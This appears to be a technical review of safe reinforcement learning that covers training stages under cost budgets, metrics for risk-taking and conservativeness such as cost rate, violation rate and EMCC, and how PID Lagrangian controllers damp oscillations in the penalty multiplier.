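Ordinary PPO is a useful comparison because it has no multiplier. The HASARD heatmaps show one PPO agent that at first alternates between hardly moving and hitting walls, then quickly exploits a good strategy once it finds one. Another, in the lava task, runs in circles to collect items and ignores the cost of the lava. These runs include wandering and greed but no retreat into caution, which fits the explanation above.

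An agent trained with PPO-PID does not always go through a stage of standing still. In one series of maps, the agent concentrates on the centre of the area before learning to use a pathway at the bottom. In the cave task, it learns to follow a winding path down, which reduces fall damage. The notes to these maps describe a change of route but no such stage.

Agents may not get through all the stages on harder levels. On Level 3 of Remedy Rush, an agent that has not discovered the goggles moves only during the brief periods of light. A PPO-Lagrangian agent trained directly on Level 3 of Collateral Damage remains overly cautious and never reaches high reward. With the same total training, agents that train on the easier levels first earn nearly three times the reward in Remedy Rush and 33% more in Collateral Damage, at similar constraint costs.

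The stages also depend on the starting policy. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) used a multiplier, λ, to train a language model that also handles images, with cost measuring how unsafe its responses were. The model could already answer questions, so it had no wandering stage, and its cost began above the safety threshold. λ rose quickly to its ceiling and stayed there while unsafe responses became less likely. Then λ, reward and cost all fluctuated, with cost near the threshold. Finally, the curves settled and λ fell to zero.

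If the multiplier λ is zero at the end of training, the agent no longer needs a penalty to stay within the cost limit. In Remedy Rush, PPO-PID finished with a cost of 4.9 and ordinary PPO reached 52.4, so the agent would probably return to collecting decoys if λ fell to zero and stayed there.

Two other studies also report high cost near the start of training, and neither describes a long harmless period before it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that new policies are usually far from safe, with sharp early spikes in cost and large swings in λ. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) reports a shorter period of high cost for a method that aims for no violation at any step, with cost peaking within the first 100,000 steps and remaining low afterwards.

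### Abrupt changes without a cost limit

Agents can also move between distinct stages without a safety constraint. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse earned more reward for reaching the cheese sooner.

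Soon after training began, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was, which eventually took it to the corner. In many runs, it then began taking a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on such a path. It began going directly to the cheese, wherever it was, only later. The policy stayed almost the same for long periods and changed relatively quickly between them.

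The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate each policy's exact regret, which is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return. They also estimated each policy's complexity, which is roughly how precisely the network's parameters must be set for the policy to work. Regret fell with each switch between the three stable policies, while average complexity across 25 runs rose from 28 in the first to 126 in the second and 329 in the last.

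Their theory explains this order for an idealised learner that weighs performance against complexity. With little experience, the learner may prefer a simple policy even if it earns less. It switches after roughly n episodes, where:

n / ln n = (increase in complexity) / (reduction in regret)

The switch raises complexity by 98, from 28 to 126. If it reduced regret by 0.1, it would come after about 8,900 episodes, and a reduction of only 0.05 would require more than twice as many. How this idealised learner relates to a real neural network in training is still an open problem, so the formula explains why plateaus might occur but does not predict their length in Doom.

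The theory fits the order of greed and refinement in Remedy Rush, since collecting everything is a simpler policy than collecting only vials and the agent learns it first. The theory does not explain the cautious stage. In the grid, the objective never changes and every switch increases the expected return. The Doom agent gives up reward that it has already learned to earn, which makes sense only because a rising λ has changed the objective.

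*WebAgent-R1* (2025) trained language models to operate websites, also without a cost limit. Reward rose quickly at first, then levelled off and fluctuated as the agents tried different strategies, until the policy stabilised. The number of interactions with a site rose in the first phase and fell in the second, because the agents had learned to work more efficiently. A drop in activity can therefore be a sign of skill rather than caution, and only the reward curve shows the difference.

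### How general is the sequence?

The four-stage account is a qualitative reading of selected runs, with no thresholds for deciding when an agent has entered a stage and no count of how many runs went through all four. Elliott and colleagues, by contrast, defined their stages numerically, assigning a policy to a stage if its distance from that stage's ideal behaviour was at most 15% of the maximum possible. They trained 14 or 15 agents in each of 12 settings.

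Even in this simple world, the mouse always skipped the intermediate policy in two of the settings, and in a third it skipped it in some runs. Elliott and colleagues also chose the setting for their 25-run complexity analysis because it produced two switches most often. HASARD has far more varied tasks and reports no counts of such switches, so it gives less reason to expect one fixed order.

A heatmap that covers 1,000 episodes can combine several policies, so an abrupt change looks gradual, and an agent that alternates between roaming and standing still looks moderately active. Heatmaps also don't show what the agent picked up. Two agents could follow nearly the same route in Remedy Rush even if only one of them took the decoys.

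Final scores from different seeds show little about how the agents learned. PPO-PID's three archived runs on Level 1 of Remedy Rush had a mean reward of 38.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.13, but they could have reached that score in different ways. With other methods, even the final scores differ between runs. On Level 1 of Armament Burden, PPOCost averaged a reward of 5.47 over three runs with a standard deviation of 7.73. Since scores cannot be negative, the spread can be that large only if two of the three are close to zero. Apparently one run reached about 16, near the human average of 18.6, while the other two learned almost nothing.

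Training logs from other tasks suggest a less orderly course. An agent that went through the four stages once would exceed its budget, drop back below it, and perhaps cross it a third time as it recovered. In two speed-limited walking tasks, Yu and colleagues counted how often PPO-Lagrangian's cost crossed the budget between consecutive log entries. It did so 5.2% of the time for a four-legged robot and 9.0% of the time for a two-legged one, or about 26 and 45 times in a log of 500 entries. Many of these crossings may be small movements around the budget late in training, which the count cannot distinguish from repeated large swings above and below it.

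## How are risk-taking and conservativeness measured over a training run?

How often an agent's cost exceeds the budget is a poor measure of how much harm the agent did or how much reward it gave up. Researchers also use other measures, and two training runs that score the same on one can score very differently on another.

### Scoring the final policy

Almost every paper reports the final return and the final episode cost, both averaged over test episodes after training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, averages both over 128 episodes.

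Ray and colleagues rank agents by a strict rule: any agent that exceeds the budget is worse than every agent that keeps to it. To compare results across tasks, they divide each agent's return by the return of ordinary PPO, and score its cost as:

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c of PPO − d)

An agent's violation score is 1 if it exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does, and 0 if it stays within the budget. Over the 18 Safety Gym environments with constraints, PPO-Lagrangian averaged a violation score of 0.026 and a normalized return of 0.24, so it removed nearly all of PPO's excess cost but earned only about a quarter of PPO's return. We can't tell from these scores whether a safe agent could have earned more.

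Final scores also leave out what happened earlier in training. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward but must stay under a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues examined how four constrained methods trained on this task. All four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier.

### Counting every unsafe step

The cost rate covers the whole run, since it divides all the cost incurred in training by the number of steps.

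Ray and colleagues measure safety over a training run by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. They call this choice "potentially controversial" and defend it on several grounds. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable, although a very long run can mask high costs early in training. The cost budget also converts directly into a limit on the cost rate.

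They prefer the cost rate to measures that count only the cost above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. This is hard to reconcile with their argument for having a budget, which is that safety has a saturation point beyond which reducing cost further isn't useful. By that argument, a run at 5 per episode would not be usefully safer than a run at 25, yet it would get a better cost rate. The cost rate makes more sense if every unsafe step does some harm and the budget is the amount of harm the designer will accept.

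Papers do not use the term "cost rate" consistently. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports an "episodic cost rate" from test episodes and a "total cost rate" from training, and only the total cost rate matches the definition above.

The cost rate does not reflect when costs occur during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable.

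### Two runs with the same cost rate

Suppose two runs each produce 100 policies, and each policy runs for 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. The cost budget is 25 per episode. In the steady run, every episode costs exactly 25. In the alternating run, every episode costs 0 under one policy, 50 under the next, and so on. Both runs incur 75,000 units of cost in 3 million steps.

To compare returns as well, suppose that every policy achieves the best possible return for its cost, which is 10 at a cost of 0, 14 at a cost of 25 and 16 at a cost of 50. Suppose also that the unsafe steps in each episode are consecutive. In the formulas below, J_k is the average cost of policy k and C_i is the cost of episode i.

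| Measure | Formula | Steady | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | Average over test episodes | 14 | 10 or 16 |
| Final episode cost | Average over test episodes | 25 | 0 or 50 |
| Cost rate | Total cost / total steps | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Summed violations, offsets allowed | Sum of (J_k − d) | 0 | 0 |
| Summed violations, no offsets | Sum of max(0, J_k − d) | 0 | 1,250 |
| Violation rate | Share of episodes with C_i > d | 0% | 50% |
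| Excess cost | Average of max(0, C_i − d) | 0 | 12.5 |
| EMCC, all batches | Average longest unsafe stretch / episode length | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| EMCC, worst 10% of batches | As above | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Unused budget | Average of max(0, d − J_k) | 0 | 12.5 |
| Return lost | Average of max(0, 14 − return) | 0 | 2 |

The final scores of the alternating run depend on when training stops. If an engineer stops it after a cautious policy, the final cost is 0 and doesn't show that the run was alternating.

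### Adding up the violations

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call the sum with offsets weak regret and the sum without offsets strong regret. They point out that a run can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode, and that earlier guarantees for algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together covered only weak regret. They object to offsets because, if a car hits a wall in one episode, driving too cautiously in the next doesn't undo the crash.

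The two-route robot's violations also add up to zero over each cycle of ten policies when negative violations can offset positive ones, but they add up to 105 without offsets. In simple test problems, Müller and colleagues found that the average violation without offsets shrank over time under their regularised algorithm but not under the unregularised ones.

CRAX includes a version of this measure called cumulative violation, which averages max(0, J_c − d) over training and divides the result by the budget. The alternating run would score 0.5, meaning that its excess cost averaged half the budget. P3O, a method that raises a cost penalty when the agent violates the constraint, had the highest cumulative violation on seven of CRAX's eight easiest tasks. It scored above 1 on Humanoid Velocity. PPO-PID had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the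 budget, even though their final scores were similar.

Tomilin and colleagues calculate these sums from evaluations run at points during training, whereas Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything the agent did while learning. The sums also compare the budget with each policy's average cost per episode, so they can miss individual episodes that exceed it. If half of every policy's episodes in the alternating run had been safe and half unsafe, each policy would have averaged a cost of 25 and the summed violations would have been zero, even though half of all episodes would still have had a cost of 50.

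### How often, and by how much?

The violation rate avoids this problem by checking each episode separately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of training episodes that exceed the limit, together with a separate figure for how severe those violations are. Excess cost combines frequency and size:

excess cost = violation rate × average amount over budget in a violating episode

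The violation rate alone can make a feasible policy look bad. A policy with a cost of 20 in half its episodes and 30 in the rest averages 25, which meets the constraint, but its violation rate is 50%, the same as the alternating run's. Its excess cost is 2.5, compared with 12.5 for the alternating run.

The two measures can also rank methods differently on safety. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using a record of their earlier episodes, without changing their parameters. One method, Safe AD, relies on that record and on inputs such as the remaining budget. Another, A-Lag, adds a multiplier and adjusts it after each episode.

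In the Ant task, a four-legged robot incurs cost by exceeding a hidden speed limit. A-Lag exceeded its cost budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%. Both had an excess cost of about 2.2 because A-Lag's violations were larger, averaging 12 above the budget compared with 6 for Safe AD.

The multiplier contributed to this pattern. With the multiplier λ held at zero, A-Lag's violation rate was 21% and its excess cost was 1.56, or about 7.4 per violation. With it active, the violation rate fell to 18% but the excess cost rose to 2.23. In HalfCheetah, another running task, A-Lag violated its budget more often than Safe AD (15.8% against 12.3%) but by less per violation (about 13 against 20).

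These figures come from deployment after training, but the same arithmetic applies to a training run. If each violation means stopping the robot for an inspection, A-Lag is clearly better in Ant, but if damage grows in proportion to the excess, the two methods are about equal.

### Long stretches of unsafe steps

None of these totals shows whether unsafe steps came one at a time or in a long stretch. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, for this purpose in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. The calculation has three steps:

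1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost and divide it by the episode's length.
2. In each batch of episodes, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average the results over all the batches in one third of training, or over only the worst of them.

Their published figures use the worst 10% of batches. To illustrate the idea, they compare two paths of similar total cost, one whose longest unsafe stretch is eight steps and one whose longest is three. They consider the longer stretch more harmful and less useful for learning, since brief crossings show the agent where the boundary lies. Whether it is more harmful depends on what the cost represents. Overheating does more damage to a motor the longer it lasts, but a robot can injure someone in a single step.

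Eckel and colleagues tested two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's experience, and three off-policy algorithms, which also reuse stored experience. They used four small navigation tasks and three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They report that EMCC fell over training for the on-policy algorithms, so the most dangerous exploration came early. For the off-policy algorithms, EMCC showed no clear trend and sometimes rose towards the end. On a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the EMCC of TRPO-Lagrangian (a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian) fell from 0.85 in the first third of training to 0.24 in the last, while that of the off-policy SAC-Lag rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

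Their tables support a weaker contrast. Between the first and last thirds of training, EMCC fell in similar proportions of the on-policy and off-policy combinations of algorithm and task (11 of 14 and 16 of 21). The average fall was larger for the on-policy combinations, at 0.21 compared with 0.09, but each figure is an average of only three runs. EMCC levels are also hard to compare between the two groups because an on-policy batch contained 10 or 20 episodes and an off-policy batch contained one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value.

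EMCC showed differences between agents that had the same cost rate. In the hardest navigation problem, the on-policy CPO and the off-policy WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50.

An unsafe policy can still have a low EMCC. In three of the navigation problems, TRPO-Lagrangian settled on a direct path through the forbidden region. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5, but its EMCC in the last third of training was about 0.2, the lowest of the five algorithms. This is close to the 0.18 produced by nine consecutive steps that incur cost in a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues say that a low, stable EMCC suggests the agent has stopped exploring if its cost also stays above the limit.

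Dividing cost by episode length corrects for robots that fall over early and so have little time to incur cost. It also makes 5 unsafe steps in a 10-step episode count the same as 500 in a 1,000-step episode.

### Measuring what caution costs

Conservativeness is harder to measure because it concerns reward that the agent could have earned but didn't. The simplest indicator is the unused budget, d − J_c. SACLag, an off-policy algorithm with a multiplier, finished the Point Goal task in CRAX at a cost of 5.4 and the Ant Velocity task at 0.4, against a budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget in both tasks and earned more reward.

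Unused budget indicates caution only if using it would have increased reward. At the easiest level of two other CRAX tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, stays within the budget. An agent that leaves budget unused there may not have given up any reward.

A more direct measure is the return lost relative to the best policy that meets the budget. As with violations, the result depends on whether gains can offset losses. The alternating run loses 4 with each cautious policy and gains 2 with each risky one, so its average loss is 1 with offsets and 2 without. Müller and colleagues use the version without offsets for both return and cost.

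For a small problem with known rules, linear programming can find the best feasible policy. For a simulated robot, nobody knows what that policy would earn. Tomilin and colleagues use the best final return among the constrained methods they tested as a substitute:

reward efficiency = area under the return curve / (best final return × length of training)

PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.51, PPO-PID 0.48 and P3O 0.59. These scores are relative, so if every method were too cautious, the best one could still score close to 1. A method that learns slowly also scores badly, however much risk it takes. A measured return-cost frontier gives a more reliable reference point but requires many more training runs.

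A third indicator is how much of the environment the agent still visits, which heatmaps show. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) counted visits to each square of a small grid island. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty, and the agent earned reward only by reaching a goal. An ordinary agent explored at first but soon began moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It avoided the water and seldom reached the goal. It had come to assign low values to every square, safe or not. An agent given its distance to the nearest water kept exploring and learned the task.

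Coverage can also shrink because an agent has become more skilled, just as the website agents became less active as they improved, or because it has settled on an unsafe path, as TRPO-Lagrangian did in the forbidden region. Distinguishing these cases requires the return and cost curves as well as visit counts.

### Careful or idle?

A robot that starts somewhere safe and never moves scores zero, the best possible value, on every measure of risk-taking above (cost rate, violation rate, excess cost and EMCC). A careful robot that finishes its task with an occasional unsafe step scores worse on all of them.

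Trained agents can also have low violation rates without having learned their task. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, Kwon and colleagues found that CDT, a method trained on recorded data, had the lowest violation rate of the three methods they compared, at 11%. But its final return was 0.01 because it had not learned to find the goal. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, FOCOPS was the only method that never exceeded the cost budget during training, but it barely learned the task.

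Some researchers combine safety and success in one score. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, warns that a policy may have a low violation rate because it rarely acts or because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of the task. Its main measure is the safe success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without a violation. A robot that completes the task in 80 of 100 trials but commits a violation in 10 of those 80 scores 70%, and a robot that does nothing scores 0%.

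*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies the same idea during training by tracking the safe goal rate, the proportion of episodes that reach the goal within the budget. In a one-room grid world, PPO-PID's rate exceeded 80% by the end of training. With two rooms, PPO-PID overreacted to the cost squares and got stuck in corners, and only the paper's own method exceeded 60%. Girstl and colleagues tuned their method for the task but left most of the others at their default settings, so the ranking is less informative than the way PPO-PID failed.

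A combined score discards information too. With a budget of 5, a successful episode with a constraint cost of 6 scores the same as one with a cost of 600, and neither scores higher than an episode in which the agent does nothing. The score also requires a clear definition of success, which some tasks lack, such as running as fast as possible under a speed limit.

### No agreed standard

When Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate in 2019, some researchers were comparing cost curves by eye and others were counting how often agents entered undesirable states. The cost rate is now the closest to a common measure of safety during training, but papers from 2026 still variously report cumulative violation, violation rate, excess cost or safe goal rate. Conservativeness has no comparable measure. Researchers usually infer it from a low return alongside a low cost, but unskilled agents can show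 the same pattern.

A claim that one method trains more safely than another depends on the measure used. If researchers published the reward and cost of every training step, others could recalculate all the measures of risk-taking from the same logs. Calculating lost return would still require an estimate of the best feasible policy's return.

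## Why does cost overshoot the budget, and how does a PID controller damp it?

When Stooke and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym, cost rose past the budget or kept swinging around it in most of the tasks. They traced the problem to the rule that updates λ. Control engineers call this integral control, and they often steady it by adding a term proportional to the current error and another that depends on how fast the error is changing. A controller with all three terms is called a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, and the PID Lagrangian method uses one to set λ.

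### A car on a hill

Cruise control is an everyday example of feedback. The controller measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to make up for disturbances, mainly changes in the slope of the road (Murray and Åström, 2019, *Cruise control*). Suppose the driver has set 100 km/h, and a hill slows the car to 95.

A proportional controller opens the throttle in proportion to the current 5 km/h shortfall. It reacts immediately but never quite restores the speed, because climbing takes extra throttle and the controller supplies that only while the car is too slow.

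An integral controller adds up the shortfall over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at 100. By then the total is large, so the throttle is open too far and the car speeds past 100. The total comes down only while the car is going too fast.

A derivative controller responds to how fast the error is changing. If a car on cruise control is losing 2 km/h every second, the controller opens the throttle before the car falls far below its set speed.

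In safe reinforcement learning, the controller adjusts λ to keep the average cost per episode at the budget. Learning disturbs this cost because the agent tends to push it upwards as it gets better at earning reward, and the strength of that push changes during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that even a λ that started at its optimal value might have to change, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

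### Why λ peaks too late

The ordinary update adds a multiple of the latest violation to λ. Leaving aside the rule that λ cannot go below zero, its value after k updates is:

λ_k = λ_0 + K_I × [ (J_1 − d) + (J_2 − d) + … + (J_k − d) ]

J_k is the average cost measured at update k, and K_I, the integral gain, is the step size previously called η. This is the same kind of integral controller as in the car example, and it overshoots in the same way.

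Suppose that cost swings between 0 and 50 around a budget of 25, in a cycle of 40 updates. It peaks at update 10 and returns to the budget at update 20. The penalty weight λ rises as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks at update 20, a quarter of a cycle after cost does. The penalty is therefore strongest when the agent has just met its budget, and it pushes cost down to 0 by update 30. λ falls from update 20 to update 40, so the penalty is weakest when cost rises through the budget again.

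Stooke and colleagues observed this quarter-cycle lag between cost and λ in DoggoButton1, a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. They describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

### The equation of a weight on a spring

Platt and Barr explained such oscillations three decades earlier in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, their work on neural networks that had to satisfy constraints. Their argument is easiest to follow for a policy with one adjustable parameter x, such as how closely a robot passes hazards.

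Let f(x) be minus the return, so that training tries to lower f, and let g(x) be cost minus budget. For simplicity, the constraint is that g must equal zero. If training runs continuously instead of in separate updates, the policy and the multiplier change at these rates:

ẋ = −f′ − λg′

λ̇ = K_I g

A dot means the rate of change over training time, and a prime means the slope with respect to x. Differentiating the first equation gives the acceleration of x:

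ẍ = −(f″ + λg″)ẋ − λ̇g′

Replacing λ̇ with K_I g and rearranging gives:

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g g′ = 0, where A = f″ + λg″

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls x towards the point where cost equals the budget, and pulls harder the larger the violation. The middle term is friction, with strength A. The policy is still moving when its cost reaches the budget, so it overshoots, just as the weight swings past its resting point.

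The swings die out if A is positive. Platt and Barr define an energy that combines the policy's motion with the stretch of the spring, which in this notation is ½ẋ² + ½K_I g². This energy changes at the rate −Aẋ², so a positive A reduces it until training settles at the budget. When A is zero, the energy stays constant and the swings continue forever.

Because A measures curvature, linear problems have no damping. The two-route robot had none because its return and cost both change linearly with the probability of taking the fast route, and the entropy bonus damped its oscillations by adding curvature. Platt and Barr also saw undamped oscillations when they used the method to decode noisy signals, a task with a linear objective.

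K_I does not appear in A. Raising it stiffens the spring, which makes the swings faster and smaller, but adds no friction.

### Adding friction with the proportional term

The proportional term makes part of λ depend directly on the present violation:

λ = K_P g + K_I × (accumulated g)

The rate of change of λ now includes K_P ġ, which equals K_P g′ẋ. Carrying this through the same derivation gives:

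ẍ + (A + K_P g′²)ẋ + K_I g g′ = 0

A positive K_P changes only the damping. Because g′² cannot be negative, K_P never reduces the damping, and it increases it wherever a change in the policy changes the cost.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) solves a one-parameter case exactly. The table applies its formula to a problem with little natural friction, where A is 0.1 and both g′ and K_I are 1.

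| K_P | Total friction | What happens to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Each swing is 85% as large as the one before |
| 1 | 1.1 | Each swing is 13% as large as the one before |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | No swings; it dies away at a rate of about 1 |
| 5 | 5.1 | No swings; it dies away at a rate of about 0.2 |

At K_P = 1.9 the system is critically damped, meaning it has just enough friction to stop the swings. More friction slows the return to the budget. Integral control alone could also stop the swings here, but K_I would have to fall from 1 to 0.0025, and violations would then decay at a rate of only 0.05.

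In separate updates, λ changes each time by:

K_I × (present violation) + K_P × (present violation − previous violation)

The second part pushes λ down when cost is falling. Suppose K_P is four times K_I and the last policy was 50 over budget. If the next one is 45 over, λ still rises, but more slowly than under integral control. If the next one is 35 over, λ falls even though the agent is still violating the constraint. This helps because, as Sohrabi and colleagues explain, such rapid improvement suggests that λ is already high enough, and raising it further would drive cost well below the budget.

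Platt and Barr had already used an equivalent of proportional-integral control, stopping their oscillations by adding a quadratic penalty, ½c g², to the objective. Any c from 0.02 to 2 worked. Stooke and colleagues discussed that method but considered theirs simpler, partly because the penalty version seemed to add a curvature term to the damping. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later doctoral thesis by one of them, Achiam (2021), showed that the quadratic penalty produces exactly the proportional-integral rule. The slope of ½K_P g² is K_P g g′, which is what the proportional term contributes to the policy's update. The extra curvature term is only a matter of notation, since the penalty version uses λ for the integral part alone.

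### Anticipating a rise in cost

The derivative term adds K_D ġ to λ, so the price goes up when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the budget. If g′ is constant, the equation becomes:

(1 + K_D g′²)ẍ + (A + K_P g′²)ẋ + K_I g g′ = 0

In effect, the weight on the spring is now heavier. The policy accelerates more slowly, so cost approaches the budget more gradually, but a heavier weight is also harder to stop once moving. If g′ varies, another term appears, which depends on how the cost curve bends and on the square of the policy's speed. Stooke and colleagues say that this helps the controller act predictively but may make it unstable.

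Lecture slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, describe the derivative term as a straight-line forecast with a horizon of K_D / K_P. Together, the proportional and derivative terms equal K_P times the violation forecast at that horizon. Suppose the budget is 25 and K_D is twice K_P. If cost is 15 and rising by 6 per update, the forecast two updates ahead is 27, so the two terms add up to a positive penalty even though the agent is still 10 under budget.

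### The algorithm, line by line

The controller starts with an accumulated violation I of zero and a previous cost of zero. After each batch of experience it performs five steps:

1. Subtract the budget from the measured cost: Δ = J − d.
2. Calculate the rise in cost since the previous measurement: ∂ = max(0, J − J_prev).
3. Update the accumulated violation: I = max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
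5. Store J as J_prev for next time.

PPO then updates the policy with the new λ, as in PPO-Lagrangian. If K_P and K_D are both zero, the procedure reduces to the ordinary update.

Step 2 keeps the derivative term ∂ from going below zero, so that it opposes rises in cost but not falls. A negative ∂ would lower the penalty whenever cost was falling, which would slow the fall.

The limit in step 3 prevents the agent from building up credit during low-cost updates. Without it, an agent that spent 50 updates at a cost of 5 would have I = −1,000. If the agent then began pursuing more reward and its cost rose to 60, it would take 29 updates at that cost for I to rise above zero. The limit in step 4 is the same as in the ordinary update.

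The table below shows seven updates of the controller with a budget of 25, K_P = 0.004, K_I = 0.002 and K_D = 0.005. It also shows the λ that integral control alone would set for the same costs.

| Update | Cost J | Δ | ∂ | I | λ, integral only | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
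| 5 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 0.140 | 0.220 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| 7 | 20 | −5 | 0 | 70 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

At update 4, for example, PID sets λ to 0.004 × 35 + 0.002 × 50 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.34. Its λ peaks when cost does, whereas the integral-only λ is still rising at update 6, when cost has halved. PID also sets a small λ at update 2, before the agent has exceeded the budget. By update 7, its λ is lower than the integral-only λ, so it is less likely to make the agent too cautious. In real training, costs would differ between the two controllers because PID's higher early λ would change the policy and probably lower the peak.

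### Noise and smoothing

Measured cost is noisy. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, each batch contained 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes, so a few unlucky layouts could move the average a lot. An integral controller smooths out this noise by adding up many measurements, while proportional and derivative controllers pass it directly into λ.

Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both terms. The proportional term uses a moving average that gives the newest measurement a weight of only 5%. The derivative term compares a moving average with its value 15 updates (about 200,000 steps) earlier. So the controller reacts more slowly than the five-step procedure suggests.

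When Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to treat demographic groups alike, a proportional term without smoothing amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable. With heavy smoothing, the controller reduced violations faster than the ordinary update and reached a higher training accuracy (92.4%, compared with 89%). The PID code in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has settings for the moving averages, the delay and the maximum value of λ.

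### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues ran their main tests on four tasks, with cost budgets of 25 in PointGoal1, 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 in DoggoButton1. Ordinary PPO exceeded all four budgets and earned more reward, which confirms that the agents had to give up reward to meet the constraints. The experimenters chose the PID gains by hand.

In DoggoButton1 with a budget of 200, cost and λ oscillated throughout training under integral control alone. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. With K_I = 0.01, runs at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 all oscillated under integral control, and setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at every budget while the robot still earned good returns.

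The most thorough test was in DoggoGoal2, where Stooke and colleagues combined five integral gains (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) with three proportional gains (0, 0.25 and 1). They trained four agents at each of the 15 settings, for about 100 million steps per agent.

| K_P | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swings become smaller and faster as K_I rises, and eventually disappear | Falls when K_I is large |
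| 0.25 or 1 | Most swings shrink to the level of the noise once K_I is above 0.0001 | Stays fairly high while K_I is below 0.1 |

The first row matches the spring equation on the size and speed of the swings, but the equation does not predict that the swings disappear, because K_I adds no friction. They may have become too small to distinguish from noise.

Stooke and colleagues plotted each setting's final return against its summed violations, without letting periods under budget offset those over it. Under integral control, higher returns came with more violations. Adding the proportional term produced high returns with relatively few violations, which no integral-only setting achieved. They called this a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but that claim is hard to assess because the original benchmark used a budget of 25 in every task and this test used 50.

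The evidence on tuning is stronger. In all four tasks, the proportional term reduced summed violations at integral gains (K_I) below 0.1, across several powers of ten. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Designers usually don't know the right K_I, so including a proportional term is much safer because a wrong guess does less damage. However, *CSPO* (2026) points out that the method also adds hyperparameters to tune.

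### Why not just use a very fast integral gain?

Stooke and colleagues tested whether the proportional term is still needed if a large K_I removes the oscillation by itself. In DoggoButton1, at a budget of 200, they compared integral control at K_I = 0.001, the same gain with a proportional term, and integral control at K_I = 0.1.

The fast integral gain removed the swings in cost, but the agent earned less reward in the long run. This loss comes from the weights in each update, which are u = λ / (1 + λ) for reducing cost and 1 − u for reward. Over the first 500 updates, the fast controller repeatedly swung u between values near 1, where the agent learns almost nothing about earning reward, and values near 0, where it ignores cost.

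Noise in the measured cost is enough to make the penalty multiplier λ swing widely when the integral gain K_I is high. Suppose the true cost is exactly at the budget, but one batch measures 30 over and the next 30 under. At K_I = 0.1, λ goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0, so the weight on reward drops from 100% to 25% and then recovers. At K_I = 0.001, λ rises only to 0.03, and the weight on reward stays above 97%. Cost can look steady at the higher gain because the agent alternates between learning to earn reward and learning to avoid cost, and the two kinds of update roughly cancel out.

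The smoothed proportional term kept u fairly steady, so the agent could learn about reward at every update.

### Tests of the derivative term

Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term separately. In DoggoButton1 at a budget of 200, they added it to integral control with gains of 4 and 5, and to proportional-integral control with gains of 2 and 4. It removed the initial overshoot in both cases. It also slowed the rise of cost towards the budget, which would give people monitoring the agent more time to step in.

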